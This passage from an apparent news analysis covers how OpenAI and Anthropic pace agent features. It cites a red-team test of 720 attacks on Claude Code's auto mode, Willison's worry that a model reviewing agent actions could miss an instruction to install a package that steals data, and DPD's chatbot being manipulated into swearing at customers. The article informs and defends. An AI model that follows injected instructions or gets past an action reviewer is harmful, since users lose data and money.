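OpenAI and Anthropic both compare their agents with people. OpenAI wants customers to trust its browser agent as they would a capable colleague who understands security. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode and that it is far less risky than the average human reviewer. In August, Anthropic published its figures on human approval along with a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode.

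People approve dangerous commands so often that a reviewing model doesn't have to be very good to beat the average human reviewer. That comparison is relevant if the alternative is a person clicking "approve" all day, but not if the alternative is to leave the ability out. Willison wanted more independent evidence, and doubted that any reviewing model could catch an instruction to install an ordinary-looking software package that steals data.

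Companies keep much of their reasoning about particular releases private. Anthropic's permissions guide gives protecting the user as the only reason for its bans, and doesn't explain why purchases went from needing confirmation to being forbidden. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain what had changed by the time its cloud browser could use signed-in accounts. Neither document, nor OpenAI's December statement, discusses how much a competitor's release affects the timing.

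Embarrassment can make a company withdraw a feature faster than any of these considerations. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its AI customer-service chatbot after customers got it to swear at them. The problem was obvious to everyone, although nobody lost money. Willison told the *Economist* in 2025 that companies might not take prompt injection seriously until somebody used it to steal millions of dollars.

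A maker could instead say in advance when it would expand or withdraw an ability. For the bills agent, it might promise to allow payments to new payees only if outside testers, after months of practice, could redirect no more than one payment in 1,000. It might also promise to suspend those payments if actual losses rose above a stated amount. Customers could then check whether the maker had kept to its standard, and the product team could cite that standard to justify waiting when a competitor released the feature first.
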